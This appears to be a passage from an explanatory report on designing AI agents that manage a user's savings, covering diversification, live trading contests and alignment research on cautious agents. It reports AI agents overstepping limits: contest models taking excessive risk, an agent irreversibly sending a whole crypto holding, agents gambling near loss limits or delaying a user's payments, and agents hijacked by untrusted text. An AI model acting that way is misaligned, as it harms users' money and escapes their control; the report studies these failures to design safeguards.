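Fees explain only part of the shortfall. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*, found that 87% of equity mutual funds trailed their benchmarks over ten years after fees, and 71% did so before fees. This is consistent with Sharpe's argument, because the funds also had trading costs, and most of them can trail if a few investors make most of the gains.

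Past results are little help to an agent trying to pick good fund managers. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues found in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* that only 4.5% of top-half large-company funds stayed in the top half for five years in a row. About 6% would have done so by chance alone.

### Frequent trading and single stocks

The agent could avoid fund fees by picking shares itself, but people who do this often earn less than the market because they trade too much. Barber and Odean's *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000) studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The average household earned 16.4% a year and the households that traded most earned 11.4%, while the market returned 17.9%. Over six years at those rates, $7,800 would have grown to $20,900 in the market and to $14,900 for the households that traded most.

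Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders earned almost the same, so the busiest traders were no worse at picking shares, and costs account for most of the gap. Many brokers have since dropped commissions, so each trade costs less today, but traders still pay the spread, the difference between a share's buying and selling prices. If buying and later selling a share costs 0.1% in spread, an agent that replaces its whole portfolio every week loses about 5% a year. An agent that runs around the clock could easily trade that often.

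Picking a few shares and holding them avoids most of these costs but adds risk. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder has calculated the lifetime returns of every American stock since 1926. By 2025, the stock market had earned investors about $91 trillion more than they would have made on Treasury bills (short-term government debt). Of the roughly 29,000 companies, 46 account for half of that sum (Morrow, 2026, *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*), and fewer than 4% account for all of it.

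Most other stocks did poorly. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, an investing website, only 28% beat the market over their lifetimes and fewer than 42% beat Treasury bills. The pattern is the same in other countries. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes a study of 64,000 stocks worldwide from 1991 to 2020, in which 2.4% of companies accounted for all the net gains.

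These figures don't mean that a randomly chosen stock has a low expected return. Suppose ten companies are each worth $100, and 20 years later nine are still worth $100 and one is worth $1,100. A fund that holds all ten has doubled. A person who picks one company at random also doubles their money on average, but nine times out of ten they gain nothing.

The extra risk is easy to calculate. Suppose every stock shares the market's volatility of 18% and has another 30% of its own, caused by events such as a failed product. The variance of a portfolio of n such stocks, in equal amounts, is

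0.18² + 0.30²/n

The portfolio's volatility is 35% with one stock, 22% with five and 18.5% with 50, but its expected return is the same. Investors can get rid of company-specific risk at almost no cost by spreading their money, so they have little reason to demand a higher return for bearing it.

With one-third of the $23,500 in an index fund, the user was better off than with a savings account by the equivalent of about $195 a year on average. If the agent puts that third into one stock instead, the extra variance leaves the user about $350 a year worse off than with the savings account. The stock would need to beat the market by 7 percentage points a year to make up for the added risk, and a portfolio of five stocks would need to beat it by 1.4 points.

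### Whether capable AI changes this

A single agent could have such an edge, because a language model can read thousands of company reports overnight and may notice something that other investors have missed. Some people also seem to have skill. *Can individual investor beat the market* (2019) tests whether successful individual traders keep winning, and leaves out the stocks they trade most to check that inside information doesn't explain their success. It finds persistent skill in a minority of them.

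Millions of users' agents can't all have an edge, because their gains have to come from other investors. Suppose agents run 1% of all actively managed money and beat the market by 5 points a year before costs. The other active investors then lose about 0.05 points a year, which they would hardly notice. If agents run half of the active money, the other active investors have to lose 5 points a year to give them the same edge, and would soon buy index funds or get agents of their own. Once agents run all the active money, their average edge is zero, apart from the small gains Pedersen describes.

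This holds even if the agents are far better than any human investor. Better analysis makes share prices more accurate, but it doesn't let everyone beat the average. A user's agent is also poorly placed to beat it. Robinhood's customers choose from the same short list of models, and professional investors can use those models too, along with faster data and cheaper trading. A publicly available model that finds a profitable pattern for one user can find it for many others.

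Companies that sell trading agents have offered little evidence that the agents can beat the market. In *The Agentic ETF*, Singh (2026) predicts that agents could run hundreds of billions of dollars in exchange-traded funds by 2030. But the paper comes from a company that sells software for such agents, and it reports no returns from a live fund. Without much better evidence, a designer shouldn't choose a default that assumes an agent can beat the market.

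### Live trading contests between models

The best-known live test is Alpha Arena, run by the American research lab Nof1, which gives each model real money to trade and publishes the results. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that no human intervenes in the trading. The contest had completed two seasons when that article appeared in late November 2026.

In the first season, held in October and November 2025, six models each traded crypto derivatives with $10,000 for about 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a 22% gain, and DeepSeek's model gained about 5%. The other four lost money, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost the most, 63%. In the second season, models traded American shares under four sets of rules. Only an experimental version of xAI's Grok made money overall, gaining about 12% on average.

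These results provide very little evidence about skill. Suppose a leveraged crypto account has a volatility of 100% a year, or about 22% over 17 days. If six traders with no skill made independent bets, the luckiest would finish about 27% ahead on average. Qwen won with a smaller gain. The second season had a different winner, but that isn't much evidence either, since the models and the market had both changed.

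Longer contests would help only slowly. Suppose an agent really does beat the market by 3 points a year, and its yearly results relative to the market have a standard deviation of 15 points. The number of years before its average lead reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, is

(2 × 15 / 3)² = 100

Running the same model in a thousand accounts at once wouldn't shorten the wait much, because the accounts would make similar bets in the same market. Testing the model on past prices is faster, but its training data may include information about which companies later did well.

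Contests are more useful for studying how models behave, because a few weeks can be enough to see whether a model trades too often, borrows heavily or ignores its limits. The large losses in the first season are better evidence that those models took too much risk than that they were bad at predicting prices.

### What robo-advisers did for their clients

Robo-advisers have a longer record than AI agents, and their main benefit has been diversification. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied an Indian broker that offered clients a tool for improving their portfolios. Clients who had held fewer than five stocks became better diversified, and their portfolios were less volatile and performed better. Clients who had held more than ten stocks gained almost no diversification, and they traded more after adopting the tool without earning higher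 returns on average.

*Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) studied a large American service that combined software with human advisers. The service moved clients who had managed their own money from individual stocks and expensive active funds into low-cost index funds, and removed their bias towards American shares. Their risk-adjusted returns improved, mainly because they took less risk. The clients who gained the most had little investment experience, held a lot of cash or traded often.

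Investors in both studies chose to use the service, so the effect of the advice is hard to separate from whatever led them to seek it. The results still make sense, because a person with three stocks can shed a lot of company-specific risk, while a person with a broad fund has almost none to shed. An agent should therefore usually leave a user's existing low-cost index fund alone.

### How Schwab earned money from a cautious portfolio

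The American broker Charles Schwab launched a robo-adviser in 2015 and advertised it with no advisory fee and no hidden fees. Every portfolio had to hold cash, from 6% in the most aggressive to about 29% in the most conservative. Schwab told clients that it had set these percentages through a disciplined method for building portfolios.

According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with lower returns for the same risk. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out at a higher rate than it paid the clients, and kept the difference. In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings.

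The SEC objected to what Schwab told clients about why they held so much cash and what it cost them, not to the cash holdings themselves. Cash looks prudent and never shows a loss, so clients had little reason to question it.

A low-variance default has the same weakness. In the $40,000 example, the agent keeps $15,700 of the $23,500 in savings. If a broker's agent leaves that money in the broker's own cash account at 0.01% instead of moving it to an insured account at 4%, the user earns about $626 less a year. That is equivalent to a 2.7% fee on the full $23,500, and more than three times the average benefit of holding equities. The agent should compare cash accounts from different providers, tell the user what its own firm earns from each option, and set the cash share without regard to those earnings.

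### Problems with index funds

An index fund can be less diversified than it seems. By late 2025, the ten largest companies made up about 40% of the S&P 500, and several of them depended heavily on demand for AI. If those ten lost half their value and the others didn't move, the index would fall by 20%, and the user would lose about $1,560 of their $7,800. A fund that holds every company in equal amounts would reduce this risk, but it has to trade more. It also holds less of the largest companies than the average investor does, which is a bet against them. That bet can be expensive because so few companies have produced most of the market's gains.

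Investors also tend to hold too many shares from their own country, a habit known as *home bias*. A few bad decades at home can then damage both their savings and their job prospects. Japan's Nikkei 225 index peaked at the end of 1989 and didn't return to that level until February 2024. A fund that holds shares from around the world relies less on any one country, so it is a better default than a purely domestic fund if the fees are similar. It still depends heavily on the United States, which made up more than 60% of the world's stock market by value in 2025.

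Index funds also rely on other investors to work out what companies are worth. Pedersen argues that if everyone held index funds, any company could sell its shares at almost any price, because nobody would check whether they were worth buying. Many bad companies would raise money and fail, and investors would eventually stop funding good ones too. This limits how far indexing can spread. The problem partly corrects itself, because as fewer people study companies, prices become less accurate and the remaining active investors can earn more. The default in the example would add very little to the problem, since it puts only a third of the money into equities.

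Herding among agents could cause trouble much sooner. FINRA has warned about it, and Singh warns that it could make prices more volatile. Suppose 100,000 users ask their agents for promising little-known AI suppliers, and each agent puts $1,000 into the same $500 million company. Together the agents would be trying to buy a fifth of it. The price would jump as they bought, so later buyers would overpay, and the price could collapse if the agents all decided to sell. The same $100 million in a world index fund would hardly move any price.

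Agents that keep a fixed equity share can steady the market. If share prices fell by 10%, the agent in the example would need to buy about $520 of equities to restore the user's share. A million such agents would buy $520 million of shares during the fall, whereas agents that judged the news for themselves might all sell. But if they all bought on the same day each month, other traders could learn the date and raise prices just beforehand. A developer can prevent this by giving each account a randomly chosen day.

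## Limits on what the agent does without asking

Diversification doesn't protect a user whose agent sends the money to the wrong person. On 22 February 2026, an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger on the social network X about $300 worth of a cryptocurrency but sent its entire holding of that currency.

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) and Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) both attribute the transfer to a misreading of plain language. The agent's builder, Nik Pash, gives a different cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. Pash says the agent was given a wallet with $50,000 in it. Strangers then created a currency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars'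 worth of these tokens and giving them to people who begged for money.

Then the agent's session crashed, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent reread its old conversations and resumed the habit, but it had lost track of the 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for about $320, it bought some tokens, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent everything.

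Estimates of the loss differ. The agent put it at a quarter of a million dollars in a post quoted by the crypto news site ForkLog, and Pash puts it at about $450,000. SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire $441K Memecoin Holdings* values the tokens at about $441,000 at the time of the transfer.

According to Pash, the agent understood the request but was wrong about its own balance. The agent's instructions included the words "make no mistakes", according to Finder. A $500 limit on each payment, set in software the agent couldn't change, would have worked better than that instruction.

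Fixed limits cover only dangers that somebody foresaw. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed more general rules for agents whose objective may be wrong or incomplete.

### Four cautious rules applied to the $23,500

Suppose the user tells the agent only to make the $23,500 grow, and the agent considers four places to put all of it. One is a leveraged fund, which borrows money to double the market's daily movements. Another is shares in a single company that the agent has read encouraging reports about.

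| Option | Agent's forecast return | Volatility | Possible loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in savings | 4% | 0% | None |
| Index fund | 9% | 18% | $9,400 if share prices suddenly fall 40% |
| Leveraged fund | 14% | 36% | $18,800 in the same fall |
| One stock | 20% | 35% | $23,500 if the company fails |

An agent that simply maximises its forecast buys the one stock. That forecast is also the likeliest of the four to be wrong.

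**Attainable utility preservation.** Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose penalising an action for changing what the agent could achieve later. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. For each goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(a), how well it could do on that goal after taking action a, and Qᵢ(∅), how well it could do after taking no action. The penalty is the total difference:

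penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|

The agent then picks the action with the highest value of

R(a) − λ × penalty(a) / Σ Qᵢ(∅)

where R(a) is the reward for its main task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can list every possible harm, but an action that destroys something valuable usually gets in the way of many goals at once, including ones the designer forgot. In small simulated worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent damage such as pushing a crate into a corner for good. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports success in larger worlds with only one.

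With money, the extra goals could be things the user might want to buy. A payment to a stranger makes all of them harder to afford, so its penalty is large. But the agent can sell a fund or a stock the next day for close to what it paid, so buying one hardly changes what the user can afford. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore gives the index fund and the single stock nearly the same penalty, and buys the stock.

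Turner and colleagues handle slow-acting harm by looking several steps ahead. Suppose the agent assumes it will hold each investment for a year, and the extra goals are to have at least $20,000 and at least $30,000 at the end. If returns follow a bell curve, the penalty is 0.24 for the index fund, 0.56 for the leveraged fund and 0.57 for the stock. The agent buys the stock if λ is below about 0.28 and otherwise keeps the money in savings. It never buys the index fund, because whenever λ is low enough for the index fund to beat savings, the 20% forecast makes the stock look better than the index fund.

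More than half of the index fund's penalty comes from its better chance of reaching $30,000. Turner and colleagues deliberately penalise gains in ability, because an agent can gain ability by avoiding shutdown. A financial agent should similarly be penalised for raising its own spending limit, but there is no reason to penalise it for making the user richer.

**Quantilizers.** MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises a proposal by Jessica Taylor that relies on what people ordinarily do. The designer supplies a distribution D of ordinary actions. The agent ranks them by its own objective, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this safe:

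probability of action a ≤ D(a) / q

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the harm from ordinary behaviour, or ten times if q is 0.1.

Suppose that 60 of 100 ordinary savers would leave the money in savings, 30 would buy the index fund, 8 would buy one stock and 2 would buy the leveraged fund. With q at 0.4, the agent keeps the 40 choices with the highest forecasts and picks one at random. It has a 75% chance of buying the index fund, a 20% chance of buying the stock and a 5% chance of buying the leveraged fund. With q at 0.1, it keeps only the top 10 choices, which exclude the index fund, so it has an 80% chance of buying the stock and a 20% chance of buying the leveraged fund.

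The result depends heavily on whose behaviour the designer copies. Customers of a trading app would give a much riskier distribution than clients of a pension adviser. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this problem and warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. Another drawback is that the random draw creates conduct variance, meaning that two users who give the same instruction can end up with different portfolios.

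Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If an agent uses a q of 0.5 for each of ten decisions, it could be up to 1,024 times as likely as an ordinary person to carry out a particular harmful sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

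Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games in which the score didn't match what the designer wanted. They did better than agents that maximised the score, but only one setting, in one task, did substantially better than imitating human players. A designer might therefore do nearly as well by having the agent copy careful savers, without ranking possible actions.

**Conservative bandits.** A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add a floor that the agent has to respect at every step:

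total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the default would have earned so far

In one example, a company wants to test new web pages without ever falling more than 10% behind its usual revenue, so the allowed shortfall, α, is 0.1. The agent uses the default until it has built up some slack above the 90% floor. It then tries something new only if a pessimistic estimate of the resulting revenue is still above that floor.

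If the default is the savings account and the reward is the account balance, an α of 0.1 lets the agent fall $2,350 behind the default. It could put up to $5,875 in the index fund and stay within that limit after a 40% fall, or put $2,350 in the one stock. If the reward is the interest earned, the agent may fall only $94 behind in the first year, which covers a 40% fall on $235. The designer's choice of reward therefore changes the limit by a factor of 25. With the balance as the reward, the $7,800 in equities from the earlier default would need an α of about 0.13.

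Wu and colleagues' main guarantee covers average rewards, so it doesn't protect against bad luck. A leveraged fund with an average return of 14% would satisfy it even in a year when the user lost most of the money. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the floor to the rewards the agent actually receives, which is what a saver needs.

**Pessimism.** Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that holds several models of how the world works. It takes the most credible ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case:

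maximise, over plans, the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts

Suppose the agent has three models, with these returns:

| Model | Agent's belief | Savings | Index fund | Leveraged fund | One stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The forecasts are right | 60% | 4% | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| The research on the company is wrong | 30% | 4% | 9% | 14% | −10% |
| Shares in general do badly | 10% | 4% | −10% | −24% | −30% |

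With β at 0.5, the agent considers only the first model and buys the stock. At 0.8, it also considers the second and buys the leveraged fund. At 0.95, it considers all three and leaves the money in savings.

The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as the user, when it estimates that the mentor's choice would beat its own worst case by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a type of event that has never happened before. A user would want this guarantee to cover events such as a first payment to an unknown account.

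The proofs describe an ideal agent that nobody can build exactly, because the calculations are intractable. Too much pessimism is also harmful. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which agents that always assumed the worst did more harm than good. A financial agent could make the same mistake, because a disaster such as the bank failing is always possible.

### Why the rules disagree

| Rule | What happens to the $23,500 |
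| --- | --- |
| Maximise the forecast | One stock |
| Attainable utility preservation, looking a year ahead | One stock if λ is below 0.28, otherwise savings |
| Quantilizer with q at 0.4 | Index fund 75% of the time, one stock 20%, leveraged fund 5% |
| Conservative bandit with a 10% floor on the balance | Savings, with up to $5,875 in the index fund |
| Pessimism | One stock, leveraged fund or savings, depending on β |

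The pessimistic agent compares average returns, so it never chooses the index fund. Any model that predicts shares will beat savings also predicts that the leveraged fund will beat the index fund. The quantilizer chooses the index fund only because many ordinary savers do. The bandit's limit comes from how much the user can afford to lose.

None of these rules replaces the earlier formula for the equity share, which includes a deduction for market variance. They were designed mainly for agents with wrong objectives or beliefs. A designer should therefore first decide what the agent may hold, then use these rules to limit what it does.

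### What the agent can learn from an instruction

*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats an instruction as evidence about what a person wants. Turner and colleagues describe it as interpreting the stated objective as merely an observation of the true one. In its simplest form, the agent uses Bayes' rule:

P(aim | instruction) ∝ P(instruction | aim) × P(aim)

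Suppose that half of users mainly want safety, 40% want growth and 10% want to speculate, and that "look after my savings" is what 30% of the safety group would type, 10% of the growth group and 1% of the speculators. An agent that receives this request should put the probabilities at about 79% for safety, 21% for growth and 0.5% for speculation. The designer has to estimate the starting figures, ideally from what users later say they meant.

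The method also assumes that people choose their words for the situations they have in mind. An instruction written when Robinhood's connected agents could trade only shares is almost no evidence of what the user wants done with options, so an agent using inverse reward design would avoid options until it learned more.

The *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues described in 2017, shows when the agent should let the user decide. Let U be the value of a proposed action to the user, which the agent doesn't know. Acting is worth the average of U, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the user approves the action only when U is positive, asking is worth

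E[max(U, 0)]

which is never less than either alternative.

For example, the agent may think there is a 60% chance that buying the index fund would be worth $200 to the user, and a 40% chance that it would cost them $250 because they need the money for a house. Buying without asking is worth $20 on average, and asking first is worth $120. The agent should ask unless the user would pay more than $100 to avoid the interruption.

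The argument depends on the user's judgement. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth $120 − $220e. Asking is better than acting only if the user is wrong less than about 45% of the time. A user who doesn't know what a leveraged fund is may be wrong nearly that often on some decisions.

### When doing nothing causes harm

The *baseline action* is the action against which a cautious agent compares its options. Researchers often use doing nothing as the baseline, but this works badly with money. If $2,000 of rent is due on Friday, attainable utility preservation penalizes paying it, because the user then has less to spend on other goals. There is no penalty for not paying, because that is the baseline.

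Turner and colleagues compare three baselines, and each has an equivalent in a bank account:

- *The starting state.* The agent compares the accounts with how they stood when it began. It then incurs a penalty for changes it didn't cause, such as the arrival of the user's salary.
- *Never having acted.* Suppose the agent earns a reward for cancelling a mistaken $500 payment. It can then reduce its penalty by sending the $500 after all, because that restores what would have happened without it.
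- *Not acting at this step.* The agent compares each action with a pause at that moment. This removes the incentive to resend the $500, and it is the version Turner and colleagues recommend, but an agent that lets the rent go unpaid still has no penalty.

The user's existing plan is a better baseline for a financial agent. Under this baseline, the agent pays scheduled bills, keeps current investments and follows standing instructions, so failing to pay the rent counts as a change.

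The baseline also affects how the agent treats the user's own decisions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that rewarding an agent for keeping options open can lead it to interfere with other people. If the user is about to spend $5,000 on a holiday, such an agent might delay the payment to preserve the money. The paper removes this incentive by giving the agent no reward for keeping a future task possible if that task would have become impossible under the baseline anyway. The proof covers only deterministic environments.

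A margin call is harder, because the existing plan may no longer be possible. Suppose a user borrowed $10,000 towards $20,000 of shares before connecting the agent. After a 30% fall, the shares are worth $14,000 and the user's stake is $4,000, or about 29%. If the broker requires 30%, it can demand more money and sell the shares if none arrives. If the agent waits, the broker chooses what to sell and when. The mandate should therefore specify a response in advance, such as selling about $670 of shares to pay down the loan and restore the 30%. The agent should not use the emergency savings to keep the loan going.

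### Why an agent may gamble near a loss limit

A simple way to limit an agent is to stop it once it has lost a certain amount. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) shows how this can backfire. If the agent's objective counts results only until it has to stop, it leaves out any further losses, which the user still bears.

Suppose the agent must stop after losing $2,000, has already lost $1,900 and has one trade left. It can take a certain gain of $50, or an even chance of gaining or losing $1,000. On average, the gamble gains the user nothing. But the agent's objective counts only the first $100 of the loss, up to the limit, so the gamble is worth $450 under that objective and the agent takes it.

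Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that agents gamble when they have little left to lose and little time left. An agent close to its limit with a long time ahead becomes very cautious, to keep earning rewards. A larger penalty for big losses doesn't solve the problem, because the objective ignores anything beyond the limit. Their model assumes a perfectly rational planner, so language models may behave differently. A later section covers how often real models breach their limits.

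The safer design also limits each order by how much the user could lose on it. If $100 of the loss limit remains and the agent allows for a 40% fall, it could buy at most $250 of an index fund. Once losses reach the limit, the agent should stop making new risky trades, but it shouldn't sell the user's index fund, because that rule would force a sale after every crash.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

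In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic recognises that stopping for human input can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It asks Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question while it continues other work, or making choices that people can reverse. It also asks Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, since that is when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

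In an earlier text that became public in late 2025, Anthropic instructed Claude to prefer cautious actions, other things being equal, and to accept a worse expected outcome in return for less variance, especially in unfamiliar situations. This instruction was about the model's conduct. An agent that applied it to investments without a measure of the user's risk aversion might keep everything in cash, which even the cautious user in the earlier calculation would not want.

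In the September 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to act only within a scope the user has agreed to. The scope covers which intermediate steps the model may take, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The model should explain likely side effects before a costly step and prefer approaches that are easy to reverse.

Both companies' guidance supports asking before a large or irreversible payment. Neither company sets a dollar limit or an equity share in these passages, so the developer of a financial agent has to choose both.

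### Risk aversion about an AI's own resources

Some researchers train AI systems to be risk averse for reasons other than protecting a user's savings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) addresses AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. If such a system is risk averse, it might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating rather than gamble on seizing much more. The training is meant to make such deals affordable.

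They trained four open models towards the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

where x is the AI's own money in dollars and α is 0.01. An agent with this function prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. It also prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5, so it doesn't refuse every gamble.

The training made the models more risk averse, most clearly in the two from Google's Gemma family. The effect in those two models carried over only weakly to decisions about a user's money. All four models also became more inclined toward immediate rewards.

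A developer shouldn't want it to carry over fully. An investor with this utility function puts m/(αs²) dollars into equities. With the earlier values of 5% for m and 18% for s, that is about $154, whether the user has $23,500 or $2 million.

### Limits for the $40,000 example

The most useful basis for a limit is how much of the money the user could get back after a mistake. The amounts below are starting points for the user in the example, and the agent needs the user's approval to exceed them.

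| Action | Can the user undo it? | What the agent may do without asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move cash between the user's own accounts | Usually, by moving it back | Move any amount that leaves $5,000 for bills |
| Buy or sell a broad index fund | Yes, but at the current price | Trade up to $10,000 per order, within the default equity share |
| Buy something by card | Often, by disputing the charge | Spend up to $200 at shops the user already uses |
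| Pay a regular bill from the bank account | Sometimes, with the payee's help | Pay approved payees up to 120% of the usual bill |
| Send a wire or instant payment to someone new | Rarely | Prepare the payment only |
| Send cryptocurrency | Only if the recipient returns it | Prepare the payment only |

**Order size.** The fund limit is higher than the payment limits because a mistaken payment can lose the full amount. If the agent buys $10,000 of the wrong broad fund and sells it after a 5% fall, the user loses $500. Each limit also needs a monthly total, or the agent could get around it with many small orders. For example, an instruction to buy $100 of a stock after every 2% drop would never breach a limit on single orders.

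**Test payments.** Splitting a large payment into smaller ones gives limited protection. Suppose the agent from the first section, which misdirects one payment in 100, splits the $20,000 into 40 payments of $500. If the errors are independent, the average loss is still $200, but the standard deviation falls from about $1,990 to $315. If the agent has the wrong account number, all 40 payments go to the wrong account. Sending $10 first and confirming that it arrived would catch that mistake and lose only $10.

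After the initial purchase, the agent could trade up to 25% of its equity holding a year without asking, or $1,950 of the $7,800. That is enough to restore the equity share after a 30% fall, which takes about $1,560, but it prevents the constant trading that cost households so much in the earlier studies.

**Leverage.** A ban on borrowing should also name leveraged funds, options and short selling (betting that a price will fall). A leveraged fund trades like an ordinary share and does the borrowing itself, so the agent could buy one without breaking a ban that covers only borrowing. Leveraged funds can lose money even when the market ends where it started. If an index falls 10% one day and recovers fully the next, a fund that doubles its daily movements ends about 2% down.

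The list of approved payees should start with the landlord, the utilities, the card issuer and the user's own accounts. The software should match account numbers as well as names, and treat a changed number as a new payee. Otherwise a scammer posing as the landlord could redirect the rent by emailing new bank details.

**Delays.** Waiting a day before an irreversible transfer gives the user time to notice and cancel it. Paying off the $6,000 card balance a day later costs about $3.60 in interest. The agent should start the wait early enough to pay bills on time.

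**Balance checks.** The agent should work out each payment amount from the request, and check the balance before and after each step. If the balance differs from its records, it should stop making new payments and trades, keep paying approved bills, and tell the user. With these checks, Lobstar Wilde would have found 52 million tokens that it couldn't account for.

The bank, the broker or a separate program should enforce these limits, because an agent can lose its instructions. Pash explains that the agent's software normally saved important facts before shortening a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step. A spending limit that existed only in the conversation would have been lost along with the record of the tokens.

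A good record isn't enough reason to remove the limits. Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that AI systems can be reliable on one task and wrong on another that looks almost the same, while users see only the average quality. Paying 500 familiar bills correctly shows little about how an agent will handle its first tax refund, foreign invoice or restart after a crash.

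## How a user authorises a departure from the default

Suppose the agent has set up the default portfolio, and a month later the user names a chip company and types "put $4,700 into it". That is 20% of the $23,500, and the default holds no individual stocks. The money belongs to the user, so the agent may buy the stock if the user authorises it. Whether this message authorises the purchase depends on who sent it, how precisely it describes the trade, whether the user understands the possible loss, and how long the permission lasts.

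Authorisation has to come from the user, through a channel that only the user controls, such as the agent's app after a login. An email that reads "move my savings to this new account" might come from the user or from someone who has broken into the user's mailbox. The agent can ask about the request in the app, but should never act on the email alone. Web pages, invoices and messages from other agents cannot authorise a departure either. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, cite earlier tests in which text from untrusted sources hijacked agents during realistic tasks.

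Even this fairly precise message doesn't say where the $4,700 should come from. The user's share in equities stays at 33% if the money comes from the index fund, but rises to 53% if it comes from savings. The agent has to ask which the user means. It should also mention that the user would lose the whole $4,700, nearly six weeks' spending, if the company failed. Permission to buy today doesn't cover buying more next month if the price drops.

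### Written authority and express powers

A broker with *discretionary authority* can trade in a customer's account without asking about each trade. Under FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, the customer must first authorise a stated individual in writing, and the firm must accept the account in writing. Even then, the firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the account often for trades that are too large or too frequent for the customer's finances.

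A broker needs no written authority to choose the time and price when a customer orders a definite amount of a specified security. This exception lasts until the end of that business day, unless the customer signs for longer. By this standard, "buy $4,700 of this stock" leaves the agent very little to decide, while "buy some chip stocks" needs full discretionary authority. A standing instruction, such as one of Robinhood's Loops, should also have a limit on total spending and an end date.

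Brokers have long needed separate approval for riskier trades. Under FINRA's *Rule 724*, which applied until 2009, a broker needed a customer's written authority to trade options at the broker's own discretion, and an options specialist at the firm had to accept the arrangement. A more senior specialist then had to confirm and record a good reason to believe the customer could understand and bear the risks. Brokers also have customers sign a separate agreement before lending them money to buy shares.

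These rules are written for a person holding the authority. An earlier proposal, described in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-22*, would have excluded software by requiring customers to name a natural person. The present wording, "stated individual", doesn't fit software well either.

American law on powers of attorney deals with broader permissions. A power of attorney lets one person manage another's property, often for years. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law, someone can grant authority to do everything they could do themselves. Even this grant doesn't cover certain acts, including making gifts, changing the beneficiary of an account, and delegating the authority to someone else. The document must expressly grant each of these because they could put the person's property and estate plan at risk. Utah's version, in the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant*,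 took effect in September 2024.

A financial agent could use a similar list. Sending money to a stranger resembles a gift, and letting a second AI agent trade resembles delegation. Under the act, most agents outside the person's family also need express permission to give themselves the person's property. A developer could likewise require its agent to get the user's express permission before buying the developer's own investment funds.

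But the act's list wouldn't protect the user from leverage. General authority over stocks includes pledging them as security for a loan, and authority to do everything includes trading options. The designer of a financial agent should therefore add borrowing, leveraged funds and options to the list.

### Cooling-off periods in Britain

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, slows down a customer's first purchase of certain high-risk investments, including crypto and shares that are hard to sell. The rules in the FCA's *COBS 4.12A Promotion of restricted mass market investments* generally work as follows:

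1. The customer asks to receive an offer, and the firm waits at least 24 hours before making it.
2. The firm addresses the customer by name and asks, "How would you feel if you lost the money you're about to invest?"
3. The customer chooses whether to leave or continue, and the firm must make both options equally prominent.
4. The customer signs a statement of what kind of investor they are, unless they have signed one in the past 12 months.
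5. The firm assesses whether the investment is appropriate for the customer.

The wait comes before the purchase, so it gives no right to a refund. Firms generally can't offer bonuses, cashback or free gifts to speed up the purchase. One example of poor practice in the FCA's *Financial Promotions for high-risk investments* is asking "are you sure?" only when customers want to leave.

The waiting period and the personal warning apply only to the first such offer from a firm. A customer who waited a day to buy $100 of crypto could buy $10,000 of it the next week without another wait. An agent should require a new wait whenever the user substantially raises the amount at risk.

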